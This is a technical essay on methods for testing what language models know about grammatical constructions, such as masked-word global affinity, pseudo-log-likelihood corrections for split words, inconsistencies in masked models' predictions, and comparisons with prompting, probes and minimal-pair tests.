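Global affinity cannot test the meaning of some constructions because they have no fixed word to hide. "He hammered the metal flat" and "A famous emperor buried scholars alive" have the same form, but the hammering made the metal flat, while the scholars were already alive when they were buried. In *Beyond Memorization*, Scivetti, Torgbi and colleagues (2025) tested large models on what follows from such sentences. On common constructions like the first, OpenAI's o1 was right 90% of the time, the same as people. On constructions like the second, which share a form with a more common one, o1 was right 46% of the time and people 83%.

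Mackintosh, Tayyar Madabushi and Bonial (2025), in *Evaluating CxG Generalisation in LLMs via Construction-Based NLI Fine Tuning*, gave a smaller Llama model extra training on thousands of such questions. Its accuracy rose from 57% to 66% on the common constructions, but only from 33% to 39% on the look-alikes, where random guessing would score 33%.

### What a failed meaning test says about the score

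Rozner and colleagues proposed global affinity as a measure of how strongly context restricts a word, not as a test of comprehension, and they treat it as one partial cue to a construction among others. But they go further in places, for example when they conclude that the distribution of words contains "rich information about constructions' syntactic and semantic properties".

The later results support that claim as a statement about text. Pythia-12B learned what "let alone" means, and it was trained only on text, so the text must contain that information. But a high affinity for "let" and "alone" can't be used to decide whether a particular model has learned the meaning, because BERT-base and Ettin-400M have almost the same affinity and only one of them passes.

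A second reply is that a model may fail a meaning test because the test is poor. Rozner and colleagues point out that answering a prompt takes skills beyond knowing the construction, such as following instructions and reasoning about sentences. Automatically written items can also be poor. One item in Mackintosh and colleagues' training set reads "Even getting the robot to succeed was tough, let alone the knapsack", which has no sensible scale. This reply is convincing for the sunglasses example and for Zhou and colleagues' prompts, but much less so for the rocks example, where the model doesn't have to answer a question, the scale is obvious, and other masked models succeed on the same sentences. A small model could still fail there because it knows too little about lifting, but then it couldn't work out what the sentence implies either.

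Masked-word probability can test meaning if the researcher hides a word that depends on the meaning. The rock test already does this for masked models by comparing "easier" with "harder" in a gap. A version closer to global affinity, which the studies above did not try, would hide the second adjective in "I couldn't lift a huge rock, let alone a ___ one". A model that has learned only that "let alone" joins contrasting things would assign a higher probability to "tiny", while one that has learned the scale should assign a higher probability to something like "gigantic". Both models would assign "alone" a probability close to 1.

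## How do word splitting and masking distort the number?

BERT's vocabulary has no entry for "souvenir", so the software splits the word into "so", "uven" and "ir". Because the model predicts these pieces, called tokens, it never produces one probability for the whole word. To score "souvenir" in "The traveler lost the souvenir", a researcher has to hide some or all of the pieces, and the result depends heavily on which ones are hidden.

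Masking one piece of a word leaves the others visible, and the model can use them to identify the masked piece. Hardly any English word except "souvenir" ends in "uvenir", so the model can predict "so" with near certainty even in a sentence where "souvenir" is an unlikely word.

Hiding all three pieces reveals how long the word is. BERT and RoBERTa put exactly one token in each masked position, so "bag" can't fill three of them. Suppose that "souvenir" has a 2% chance of filling the gap, and that all words of three tokens together have a 5% chance. Fixing the length at three tokens then raises the chance of "souvenir" to 40%. (In practice three masks can also hold three short words, such as "old leather bag", which pulls the number down again.)

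Three masks also produce three lists of probabilities, and Rozner and colleagues note that turning these into one probability for a word is not trivial. Torroba Hennigen and Kim point out in *Deriving Language Models from Masked Language Models* (2023) that multiplying them treats the positions as independent. If a gap of two tokens is equally likely to hold "San Francisco" or "Los Angeles", each of the four words gets 0.5 in its position. Multiplying then gives "San Francisco" 0.25 instead of 0.5, and gives "San Angeles" 0.25 too.

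### Scoring whole sentences

Researchers who score whole sentences can't avoid split words so easily. The usual score for masked models is the pseudo-log-likelihood, which Salazar, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Masked Language Model Scoring*, tested on speech recognition, translation and grammar. It hides each token in turn and adds up the log probabilities of the original tokens:

$$\mathrm{PLL}(S) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(s_t \mid S_{\setminus t})$$

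Here $s_t$ is the $t$-th of the sentence's $n$ tokens, and $S_{\setminus t}$ is the sentence with that token masked. If every word is a single token, this is the sum of the logs of the words' global affinities. The idea goes back to the statistician Julian Besag, who worked with joint probabilities that were too hard to calculate. In the 1970s he replaced them with the product of each variable's probability given all the others.

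Salazar and colleagues' score worked well on BLiMP, a benchmark of 67,000 English minimal pairs. BERT and RoBERTa beat GPT-2 by up to 3.9 percentage points overall, and by about 10 points on some patterns, such as restrictions on where words like "ever" can appear.

The total differs from the log probability of the sentence because words that predict each other hardly affect it. BERT-base gives "let" and "alone" probabilities of about 0.999 when the other word is visible, so the phrase lowers the total by only about 0.002. A left-to-right model would give "let" a low probability, since few sentences continue that way, and then give "alone" a high one.

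### The inflation of split words and its correction

The pieces of a split word predict each other in the same way, so rare words can look very probable. Kauf and Ivanova (2023), in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, documented the problem and compared two remedies. The one they recommend hides the target piece and all later pieces of the same word, but leaves the earlier pieces visible:

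$$\mathrm{PLL}_{\text{l2r}}(S) = \sum_{w=1}^{|S|} \sum_{t=1}^{|w|} \log P\left(s_{w_t} \mid S_{\setminus s_{w_{t' \geq t}}}\right)$$

The outer sum runs over the words of the sentence and the inner sum over the tokens of each word. $s_{w_t}$ is the $t$-th token of word $w$, and the condition $t' \geq t$ selects that token and those after it in the word. The score of a one-token word does not change. The other remedy masks the entire word while predicting each of its tokens.

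With invented probabilities, the three methods might score "souvenir" as follows:

| Method | "so" | "uven" | "ir" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide one piece at a time | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Hide the piece and later ones | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.99 | 0.003 |
| Hide the whole word | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.00001 |

If "bag" has a probability of 0.10 in the same gap, the first method ranks "souvenir" far above it. The third method scores "souvenir" too low because it leaves out how much more likely "uven" becomes once "so" is in place. The second method avoids both errors but still reveals the number of tokens in the word, which Kauf and Ivanova acknowledge as a limitation.

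They checked the scores on short sentences in which BERT's software splits about 20% of the words. Sentences with more tokens should generally be less probable, but the original score tended to make them more probable. Both remedies reversed this, and they also brought BERT's scores much closer to GPT-2's. On BLiMP, the differences were smaller:

| Model | One piece at a time | Piece and later ones | Whole word |
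|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 84.2% | 84.7% | 83.1% |
| BERT-large | 84.8% | 85.0% | 82.6% |
| RoBERTa-base | 85.4% | 86.7% | 85.4% |
| RoBERTa-large | 86.5% | 87.5% | 85.9% |

The recommended correction adds between 0.2 and 1.3 points. The effect is probably small because the two sentences of a minimal pair share most of their words, so most of the inflation cancels. The inflation can't cancel when the sentences differ in one word and the software splits only one of the two differing words.

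### Current practice

*BLiMP-RO* (Popa, Feroiu and colleagues, 2026) tested knowledge of 50 patterns of Romanian grammar. It scored the masked model RoBERT with Kauf and Ivanova's word-level correction, then adjusted the result for word frequency and sentence length. RoBERT chose the right sentence in 92% of the hand-written items, compared with 96% for native speakers.

Oba and Sugawara, by contrast, used Salazar and colleagues' method for the masked models in their benchmark of nine constructions, and divided the score by the number of tokens. Dividing makes the inflation worse, because a split word adds almost nothing to the total but several tokens to the count. If five other tokens each have a log probability of −2, adding "bag" from the example above gives an average of −2.05, while adding "souvenir" gives −1.26. Even with the corrected score, "souvenir" gives −1.98, still slightly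 better than "bag". The inflation should cancel in most of their pairs, but it might not when the two statements differ in a name, such as "Gianna" or "Nancy", and the software splits only one of them.

*Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) uses a cruder method, hiding a fixed number of tokens starting with the target, whether or not they belong to the same word. The researchers tried one mask and six masks and kept whichever scored better on each task, which tends to inflate the model's scores a little. Six masks would ruin a test of the causal excess construction. In "It was so big that it fell over", they would cover everything from "so" to the end, including the clause that makes "so" obligatory. The researchers also warn that a single mask could make split words score too low, whereas Kauf and Ivanova found that it makes them score too high.

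A more thorough solution is to change the model. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) describes a masked model that computes the probability of a whole hidden word directly, so a researcher can mask one word at a time, whatever its length. That would extend global affinity to all words in models built this way, but BERT and RoBERTa would still need a workaround.

The choice of score does not always matter much. *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* repeated its tests of meaning with pseudo-log-likelihood, and the top three models were the same as when it compared single words.

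### What single-token studies leave out

Rozner and colleagues avoided these problems by testing only words that are single tokens. They say this was not a substantial limitation, since most of the words they encountered qualified. This is true for fixed slots, where the words they tested, such as "so", "let" and "with", are all common.

The restriction is a bigger problem for other studies. It partly explains why the affinity maps covered only 40 affective and epistemic sentences. In the study of phrases like "day after day", it limited the nouns to those with their own entry in RoBERTa's vocabulary, which are mostly familiar words. The best test of whether a pattern is general would use rare or invented nouns, as psychologists do with children, but the software splits such nouns. By Kauf and Ivanova's count, RoBERTa's software splits 25% of the words in the Brown corpus, a standard collection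 of American English.

Rozner and colleagues didn't need to drop the nine comparative slots whose original word was split into several tokens. They could have put a single mask in each slot and calculated the share of comparatives among the predictions, because that calculation doesn't depend on the original word.

Masking can also inflate the scores of single-token words. A word of two or more tokens can't fill a single mask, so single-token words share the probability it would have had. If split words would fill a gap 25% of the time and a single-token word would fill it 30% of the time, that word would score 0.30/0.75, or 0.40. This should hardly change the score of "so" in causal excess sentences, where almost no other word is grammatical. It could matter a lot in gaps that admit thousands of nouns, and in languages such as Turkish that build long words out of many parts. Kauf and Ivanova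 warn that their correction may not carry over to such languages.

### Predictions that contradict each other

The link between global affinity and sentence probabilities depends on all the predictions coming from a single joint distribution, which is only approximately true of masked models. Statisticians call a set of predictions compatible if some joint distribution would produce all of them, and incompatible otherwise.

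The simplest case has two positions and two possible words for each. A joint distribution assigns probabilities to the four pairs of words. These must add up to 1, so only three of them are free. A masked model makes four separate predictions: one for the second word after each possible first word, and one for the first word before each possible second word. Each prediction divides the probability between two words, so it contains one free number. The predictions therefore have four free numbers, one more than a joint distribution has, so they can contradict each other.

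A left-to-right model's predictions cannot contradict each other in this way. For a two-word sequence with two possible words in each position, it has three free numbers, one for the first word and one for the second word after each possible first word. *Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models* (Young, Chen and You, 2023) gives the general count. For a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens and a sequence of length $L$, a joint distribution has $|V|^L - 1$ free numbers, while predictions with one token hidden have $L(|V|^L - |V|^{L-1})$. With a large vocabulary, that is nearly $L$ times as many.

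An example adapted from theirs shows what a contradiction looks like. Suppose a sentence begins with "Brown" or "White", followed by "cats" or "dogs", and continues "are the most common type of pet". A masked model makes these invented predictions:

| Visible word | Prediction for the hidden word |
|---|---|
| "Brown" | "cats" 0.75, "dogs" 0.25 |
| "White" | "cats" 0.25, "dogs" 0.75 |
| "cats" | "Brown" 0.67, "White" 0.33 |
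| "dogs" | "Brown" 0.33, "White" 0.67 |

Each line is reasonable by itself. After "Brown", "cats" is three times as probable as "dogs", and after "White" it is a third as probable. Dividing 3 by 1/3 gives an odds ratio of 9. In the other direction, "Brown" is twice as probable as "White" before "cats" and half as probable before "dogs", which gives an odds ratio of 4. But in any joint distribution, both calculations must give

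$$\frac{P(\text{Brown cats}) \times P(\text{White dogs})}{P(\text{Brown dogs}) \times P(\text{White cats})}$$

No probabilities for the four pairs fit all the predictions, because 9 does not equal 4. The gap between their natural logarithms is 2.20 − 1.39 = 0.81.

The contradiction can even affect which pair is more probable. In going from "Brown cats" to "White dogs", changing the colour first multiplies the probability by 1/2, and then changing the animal multiplies it by 3, so "White dogs" is 1.5 times as probable as "Brown cats". Changing the animal first gives 1/3 × 2, so "White dogs" is only two thirds as probable.

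### The rectangle test

In *Mixing Times of Glauber Dynamics on Masked Language Models*, Sana, Wolf and colleagues (2026) test real models with this comparison. They treat the four versions of the sentence as the corners of a rectangle and add up the log ratios along the two routes from one corner to the opposite one. If the predictions are compatible, the two totals are equal. For each model, they try 300 random rectangles in passages of web text, choosing replacement words from the model's top 50 predictions.

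| Model | Mean gap | The gap as a factor |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.644 | 1.9 |
| BERT-large | 0.798 | 2.2 |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.705 | 2.0 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.735 | 2.1 |
| ModernBERT-base | 0.753 | 2.1 |
| GPT-2 | 0 | 1 |

The invented pet example is therefore about as contradictory as a typical rectangle in BERT-large. GPT-2's score of zero doesn't measure how good its predictions are, because any left-to-right model scores zero on this test, even before training.

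Young and colleagues had found much the same thing in 7,431 sets of neighbouring token pairs, with mean gaps of 0.836 for RoBERTa-base and 0.792 for RoBERTa-large. The two studies disagree on whether the larger model is more consistent, so size probably makes little difference. Sana and colleagues also found larger gaps between words that strongly influence each other. This is a problem for research on constructions, because the words in a construction usually influence each other strongly.

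A model that reached the best possible score in training would predict the true probabilities of English, which are compatible. The training objective therefore allows contradictions in an imperfect model but doesn't require them, so it is a little misleading for Sana and colleagues to call the incompatibility an artifact of the objective.

### What the gaps mean for one hidden word

This problem has little effect on a score read from one hidden word. The probability of "so" in "It was ___ big that it fell over" comes from a single prediction, whose probabilities add up to 1 whether or not they are consistent with predictions at other positions. RoBERTa's success at separating causal excess sentences from the others doesn't depend on a joint distribution.

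Moving from that score to sentence probabilities does require the model's predictions to fit a single joint distribution. If they don't, a model that makes "so" 100 times as probable as "very" in the gap need not make the whole sentence exactly 100 times as probable with "so". Pseudo-log-likelihood is more affected by this problem because it combines predictions from every position. Salazar and colleagues wrote that masked models learn an underlying joint distribution. Sana and colleagues object to using the score as if this were true, but they did not measure how much contradictions between the predictions distort it.

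The gaps also show that some predictions are inaccurate, since at least one of two contradictory predictions must be wrong. Suppose the odds of "so" were off by a factor of 2.2, the largest in the table. A score of 0.9 could then fall to 0.80, and a score of 0.6 could rise to 0.77. Both would stay on the same side of Rozner and colleagues' threshold of 0.78, and few of their sentences scored between 0.6 and 0.9, so an error of this size would change few of their results. Each gap also combines errors from four predictions, so any single prediction is probably off by less. In the idiom test, where the scores of the two groups overlap much more, errors of this size could change many answers.

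Torroba Hennigen and Kim tried removing the contradictions. For pairs of hidden tokens, they calculated the joint distribution whose predictions came closest to BERT's, then used it to predict one token from the other. They measured the results by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among. For randomly chosen pairs, BERT-large improved from 9.50 to 8.57 on one set of texts and got slightly worse, from 3.80 to 3.88, on another. No change for either size of BERT was larger than about 10%, which suggests that the contradictions do only limited harm to predictions of a single word. The repair is impractical for routine use because each pair required more than 28,000 runs of the model.

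When a method hides several tokens, the order in which it reveals them can also change the score. Wagner, Slavutsky and Abend (2024), in *CONTESTS*, hid two neighbouring words and calculated their joint probability in two ways, revealing either the first word or the second before predicting the other. The results should be equal, but in masked models the differences varied widely from pair to pair, although they centred close to zero. Kauf and Ivanova's correction reveals the pieces of a word from left to right, so starting from the last piece would presumably give a different score. Left-to-right models' predictions were also inconsistent when Wagner and colleagues prompted them to fill in missing words, so switching to such a model isn't an easy fix.

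### A language with known probabilities

Consistency tests compare a model with itself, so a model can pass them and still be wrong. Nobody knows the true probability of a word in a gap in an English sentence, so Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Transparency at the Source*, trained models on an artificial language for which they could calculate it.

They derived a grammar from 500,000 sentences in books that software had already analysed. It has about 2.5 million rules, each with a probability, and they used it to generate 7.5 million sentences. For a gap with context $c$, the true probability of a word $w$ is

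$$P(w \mid c) = \sum_j P(j \mid c)\,P(w \mid j)$$

where $j$ runs over the grammar's categories, such as different kinds of noun. The first factor is the probability that the gap belongs to category $j$, given the words around it, and the second is the probability that this category produces $w$. Jumelet and Zuidema worked out an efficient way to calculate the first factor from all possible analyses of the sentence.

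They then trained small versions of five models and compared their predictions with the true values:

| Model | Perplexity | Lowest possible | Variance explained ($R^2$) | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (masked) | 71.9 | 63.9 | 92.7% | 0.969 |
| RoBERTa (masked) | 71.8 | 63.9 | 92.7% | 0.969 |
| DeBERTa (masked) | 71.1 | 63.9 | 93.0% | 0.970 |
| GPT-2 (left-to-right) | 192.8 | 183.1 | 97.0% | 0.984 |
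| OPT (left-to-right) | 194.2 | 183.1 | 96.7% | 0.983 |

The last two columns compare log probabilities. A model that knew the grammar perfectly would still have a perplexity of 63.9, because many words fit most gaps. The masked models' perplexities were 11% to 13% above that limit, so on a geometric average they gave the original word about a tenth less probability than a perfect model would. The left-to-right models came within about 6% of their own limit, although predicting from the left alone is harder. They also kept improving with more training text, while the masked models levelled off at about 500,000 sentences.

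Jumelet and Zuidema's experiment with an artificial language is the most direct evidence that masked probabilities can match the true ones well. But they treated every word as one token and skipped the rarest words, so the experiment doesn't test the effects of word splitting. Their models were also small, with about 10 million parameters compared with 355 million for RoBERTa-large, and the artificial language lacks some of the links between words that real English has.

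The figures are also averages over all words. Constructions like causal excess are rare, so a model's probabilities for them could be badly wrong without changing the average much. To test this, one could add a rule to the grammar that makes "so" obligatory before certain adjectives with a "that" clause, generate new sentences, and compare the trained model's score for "so" with the true probability.

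## How does the score compare with prompting, trained probes and sentence pairs?

Prompting is the most obvious way to test whether a model has learned that "It was so big that it fell over" requires "so". A researcher shows the model that sentence and the same one with "very", and asks which is better English. The researcher could also train a probe (a small classifier) on the model's internal vectors, or compare the probabilities the model assigns to the two whole sentences. These methods often disagree, and each can fail for reasons unrelated to grammar.

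### Asking the model

Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared prompting with probabilities in three Flan-T5 models from Google and three GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models from OpenAI. In one experiment, they compared the probabilities of sentences such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". They also asked the models which of the two was better English, or whether a single sentence was good English.

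The probabilities nearly always gave more correct answers than prompting did. Prompting worked better when the model saw both sentences than when it saw only one, at least for models that beat chance. Across the experiments, the less a question resembled ordinary word prediction, the less the answers agreed with the probabilities.

A model needs more than knowledge of grammar to answer such a question. Hu and colleagues imagine a model whose training text never contained the word "grammatical". It could have learned the same sentence patterns as any other model and still be unable to say which sentences are grammatical. Hu and Levy therefore conclude that a failed prompt is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks the knowledge.

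*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) tested 21 open models on about 1,000 sentence pairs. Probabilities did better than prompting in models with fewer than 70 billion parameters, and prompting did better in larger models. Both methods were accurate overall, but they agreed only weakly on individual pairs, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.25 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

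Song and colleagues also tested whether a model's prompted answers report its own probabilities. If they do, the answers should match that model's probabilities better than those of a nearly identical model, such as the same model trained from a different random starting point. The researchers found no such advantage, so a prompted answer can't substitute for a probability that can't be measured.

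Models can do much better when prompted than when judged by their probabilities. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, tested 17 recent models on 282 pairs of sentences whose meaning depends on stress. If Mary gave one book to her teacher and another to her friend, "Mary only gave her teacher a BOOK" is true and "Mary only gave her TEACHER a book" is false. Every model's probabilities favoured the right sentence more often than chance. When asked, the largest Gemma 4 model chose the right sentence 95.3% of the time, far more often than its probabilities favoured it.

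Pasternak's explanation is that models rarely write capitals or bold type unprompted, which makes the probabilities of sentences that contain them less reliable. In a second experiment, random strings of symbols marked the stressed word, and accuracy fell more for probabilities than for forced choices in nearly every model. This supports the explanation, but both sentences of a pair contain a marker, so its rarity alone should not affect which sentence scores higher. For the explanation to hold, the models' estimates must also become less accurate in unfamiliar text. Global affinity could become less accurate for the same reason when constructions are rare in the training data.

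Two other studies also found an advantage for prompting. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) reports that prompts in the language being tested gave better results than raw probabilities, with the largest gains in languages with little training text. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that prompting also did better on scalar inferences, such as the step from "some" to "not all". The second result is weaker evidence because the study counted every "true" answer as correct, so a model that tended to answer "true" would score well.

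### Answers that depend on position

A model's answer to a prompt can also depend on which sentence is labelled A and which B. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych, 2026) tested this with 1,444 sentence pairs. The researchers asked 19 models which sentence in each pair followed standard Ukrainian, then swapped the order and asked again. Ten of the models chose the same sentence both times in fewer than 5% of pairs, because they nearly always picked the same letter.

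Babarytskyi and colleagues conclude that the prompted accuracy of such models measures a preference for a position. That is true if each pair is shown in only one order, but they averaged the model's preference over both orders, which cancels a constant preference for one letter. Suppose a model favours A by 3 units of log probability and the correct sentence by 0.5. Its preference for the correct sentence is 3.5 when that sentence is A and −2.5 when it is B. It answers "A" both times, but its preference for the correct sentence averages 0.5. One of the 19 models had the third-highest prompted accuracy although it chose the same sentence in both orders on fewer than one pair in five. It may well have had some grammatical knowledge that its answers did not show.

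A model that chooses correctly in both orders can apply what it knows to a direct comparison, but it may not use that knowledge when it writes. Pasternak discusses the possibility that models judge sentences using facts they know about language, much as they might know a bread recipe. For example, a model could pass because it has read a textbook's explanation of "so ... that".

### Training a probe

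Probes, such as the perceptrons that Zhou and colleagues trained to recognise causal excess, do not require the model to understand a question, but they may learn the task themselves.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes to recover parts of speech from the vectors of ELMo, an early language model. They also trained probes on a control task, in which every word had a random label from the same set of 45 tags. "Dog" might get the tag for a past-tense verb and keep it wherever it occurred. Because the labels were random, a probe could only memorise them. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as the accuracy on real parts of speech minus the accuracy on the random labels.

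| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| With one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The more complex probe was slightly more accurate on parts of speech, but it was nearly as good at learning random labels, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Accuracy and selectivity can also favor different layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

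*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random labels make an unnatural task. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so a probe that only memorised would do best. The criticism is fair, and it means that low accuracy on the control rules out memorisation but not other shortcuts. In the "so" test, Zhou and colleagues had already kept their probes from relying on memorised adjectives by testing them on new ones. Giving each adjective a random label would add nothing, because no probe could guess the labels of adjectives it had not seen.

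A better control tests for the specific shortcut the researcher suspects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used one for probes on states from a model's step-by-step reasoning, where a state's position in the chain partly predicted its label. The researchers shuffled the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis still did better with the real labels, by 0.26 to 0.28 AUC on average. The equivalent for "so" would be to shuffle the labels only among sentences with the same adjective. A probe that relied only on the adjective would then do about as well with the shuffled labels as with the real ones.

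### Separating grammar from probability

Grammatical sentences are usually more probable than their ungrammatical partners, so a probe trained to detect grammaticality might be detecting probability instead. Li and Kim tested this in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models* (July 2026), using 25 left-to-right models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters.

Their probe is about as simple as a probe can be. They took the vector at the last token of each sentence, averaged the vectors of the grammatical sentences and those of the ungrammatical ones, and subtracted one average from the other:

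$$\theta = \mu_{\text{grammatical}} - \mu_{\text{ungrammatical}}$$

The probe labels a new sentence grammatical if $\theta \cdot x > 0$, where $x$ is its vector after centring. The probe's only weights are $\theta$, so it has little capacity to learn the task.

First, they built the probe from examples in linguistics articles and a textbook, and tested it on the 67 sets of sentences in the BLiMP benchmark. The probe succeeded on a set if its accuracy was significantly higher than that of probes built from shuffled labels, and at least five percentage points higher. It succeeded on 13.4% of the sets with the smallest model and 94.0% with the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.

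For the test of probability, they chose the training sentences in three ways:

| Condition | Grammatical sentences | Ungrammatical sentences | Change in accuracy across the 25 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | any | any | |
| Favour | most probable 20% | least probable 20% | −2.61 to +1.53 points |
| Counter | least probable 20% | most probable 20% | −3.19 to +6.12 points |

In the Counter condition, a probe that relied on probability would learn to call improbable sentences grammatical and should fail on ordinary test sentences. The largest loss was only 3.19 points, and some models improved. Li and Kim conclude that the probes detect grammaticality and not just probability.

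The evidence is good, but the probes are not very accurate. In the five models with the strongest results, successful probes averaged 66.6% on English, where guessing gives 50%. A loss of three points is about a fifth of their advantage over guessing, so probability may still contribute a little in some models. The probes also picked up traces of other properties. In Li and Kim's tests, they succeeded in 11.2% of cases on differences such as plausibility and truth, compared with 55.9% across different grammar sets. Removing the direction associated with those properties hardly affected the probes' success on grammar.

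Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. They took 50,000 sentences from books and newspapers, made damaged copies by inserting, deleting or shuffling words, and trained probes to tell the originals from the copies. On BLiMP sentences taken individually instead of in pairs, the probes had an AUC of 0.71 to 0.79 in six models, compared with 0.58 to 0.62 for sentence probability. But the probes did worse than probability on pairs that differed only in plausibility, such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle", as one would expect if the probes respond mainly to grammar.

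Both studies weaken Roni Katzir's claim that a distinction between likelihood and grammaticality is foreign to language models, but they do not establish that the models use the distinction. A probe can find information that has no effect on predictions, as Li and Kim acknowledge. One could test whether a model uses the distinction by shifting a sentence's vector along $\theta$ and checking whether the model's predictions change. Global affinity doesn't have this problem because it is itself one of the model's predictions.

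A failed probe is even harder to interpret, because the information might be in another layer or in a form the probe cannot extract. Li and Kim used only the final layer, while Wang and colleagues generally got their best results from the middle layers.

### Comparing two whole sentences

Minimal pairs also use the model's predictions directly, and they work because a well-chosen pair shares a message. They can still give a different verdict from global affinity. Suppose that two models give these relative probabilities to versions of one sentence (the numbers are invented):

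| Version | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| "It was so big that it fell over" | 30 | 97 |
| "It was too big that it fell over" | 60 | 1 |
| "It was very big that it fell over" | 1 | 1 |
| Any other single word before "big" | 9 | 1 |
| "It was big that it fell over" | 10 | 200 |
| **Global affinity of "so"** | **0.30** | **0.97** |
| **Pair test, "so" against "very"** | **pass** | **pass** |
| **Pair test, "so" against no word** | **pass** | **fail** |

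Model A passes both pair tests, although it gives the ungrammatical "too" a higher probability than the correct word. Its low global affinity of 0.30 reflects this error because that score includes every rival word. Model B has an excellent global affinity but gives a higher probability to the sentence with no word in the gap. It has learned which word belongs before "big" but apparently not that a word is needed. Global affinity can't detect this because the mask symbol already indicates that there is a word. Comparing sentences of different lengths slightly disadvantages Model B, though, because the shorter sentence has one fewer word to predict.

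A pair test also requires an ungrammatical version of each sentence. "I was so certain that I saw you" stays grammatical if "so" is changed to "very" or removed, so a pair test of grammar can't use it. Rozner and colleagues needed such sentences as a control, and global affinity can score them.

In the Ukrainian study, the models did badly on pairs testing the vocative, the form that standard Ukrainian uses to address someone. For example, a speaker calling a man named Oleh should say "Olezhe". On average, the models gave the vocative sentence the higher probability in only 15.3% of pairs, compared with 95.1% correct on subject-verb agreement. Length explains part of this, because vocative forms take about half a token more. Dividing by the number of tokens raised the figure to 32.3%, still far below chance. But a model with extra training on Ukrainian scored 95.0% with that correction, so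 the test sentences are not the problem. The other models may have seen too little Ukrainian, or their training text may often have used the ordinary form of the name. In the second case, the probabilities would accurately reflect usage rather than the official standard.

### Rebuilding a sentence from one word

Kim, Khilnani and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstruction Probing*, developed a method for masked models that needs no trained classifier. It measures how much the vector of one word reveals about the other words in its sentence. For "Buddy chased the cat", the steps are:

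1. Run the model on the full sentence and save the vector for "Buddy" at every layer.
2. Run it again with every word except "Buddy" masked, and put the saved vectors in place of the new ones for "Buddy".
3. Record the probability $p$ of "chased" in its position.
4. Mask all the words, remove the information about word order, and record the probability $q$ of "chased".
5. Compare the two with the log odds ratio:

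$$\mathrm{LOR} = \ln\frac{p/(1-p)}{q/(1-q)}$$

The baseline $q$ reflects little more than how common "chased" is in general. If $q$ is 0.01 and the saved vector raises the probability to 0.20, the log odds ratio is about 3.2.

Kim and colleagues applied this method to 10,000 sentences with BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. A word's vector helped most in predicting nearby words and words with a direct grammatical link to it, but it rarely identified them exactly. The original word was among the top ten predictions 22.1% of the time in BERT and 7.9% in RoBERTa.

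Some of these gains come from "Buddy" itself, which makes some words more likely than others even without the rest of the sentence. Kim and colleagues separated the effect of the word's identity and position from the effect of the surrounding sentence, and found that identity and position accounted for most of the gain. A large log odds ratio between two words therefore does not show that the model has identified a grammatical link between them in that sentence.

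Local affinity can miss a link when two words give the same clue, as "band" and "concert" do for "Green Day". Reconstruction probing complements it by revealing one word at a time, so it could detect the link from each word. But a sentence with all but one word masked is very unlike the training data, in which most words were visible, so a low result may partly reflect the strange input.

The score also measures something different from global affinity. The saved vector for "Buddy" comes from a run in which "chased" was visible, so it may just contain information about that word. When a researcher calculates global affinity, the model never has access to the hidden word.

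### A substitute for left-to-right models

Most leading models read from left to right and therefore have no global affinity scores. A researcher can still score the complete sentence with each word that might fill the gap and divide by the total, and a short list of rivals makes this much cheaper than using the whole vocabulary. Let $a$ be the text before the gap, $b$ the text after it, and $R$ a list of candidate words that includes the original. Then

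$$A(w) = \frac{P(w \mid a)\,P(b \mid a, w)}{\sum_{v \in R} P(v \mid a)\,P(b \mid a, v)}$$

The first factor is how likely the word is after "It was". The second is how likely the rest of the sentence is after that word. With invented numbers:

| Word | Probability after "It was" | Probability of "big that it fell over" after the word | Product | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| so | 0.02 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.978 |
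| very | 0.03 | 4 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.012 |
| too | 0.01 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.010 |

Without the rest of the sentence, "very" is more likely than "so". Including the rest makes "so" more likely and raises its score from 0.02 to 0.978. The meaning test in *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* also relied on later words affecting the score. For left-to-right models, it compared the probabilities of whole follow-up sentences so that the words after "easier" or "harder" counted too.

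The score's main weakness is the list of rivals, because every missing rival inflates the score. If a researcher left "too" off the list for Model A above, the score of "so" would rise from 0.30 to 0.75, just below Rozner and colleagues' threshold. One solution is to take the top 50 suggestions from a masked model and add any others a linguist can think of.

Comparing sentence probabilities has some advantages over the masked-word score. It can score a word that the software splits into several tokens, as it may with "sufficiently", by multiplying the probabilities of the pieces. It can also include the sentence with no word in the gap, which would have exposed Model B's mistake. And the sentence probabilities come from a single joint distribution, so they can't contradict one another as a masked model's predictions can.

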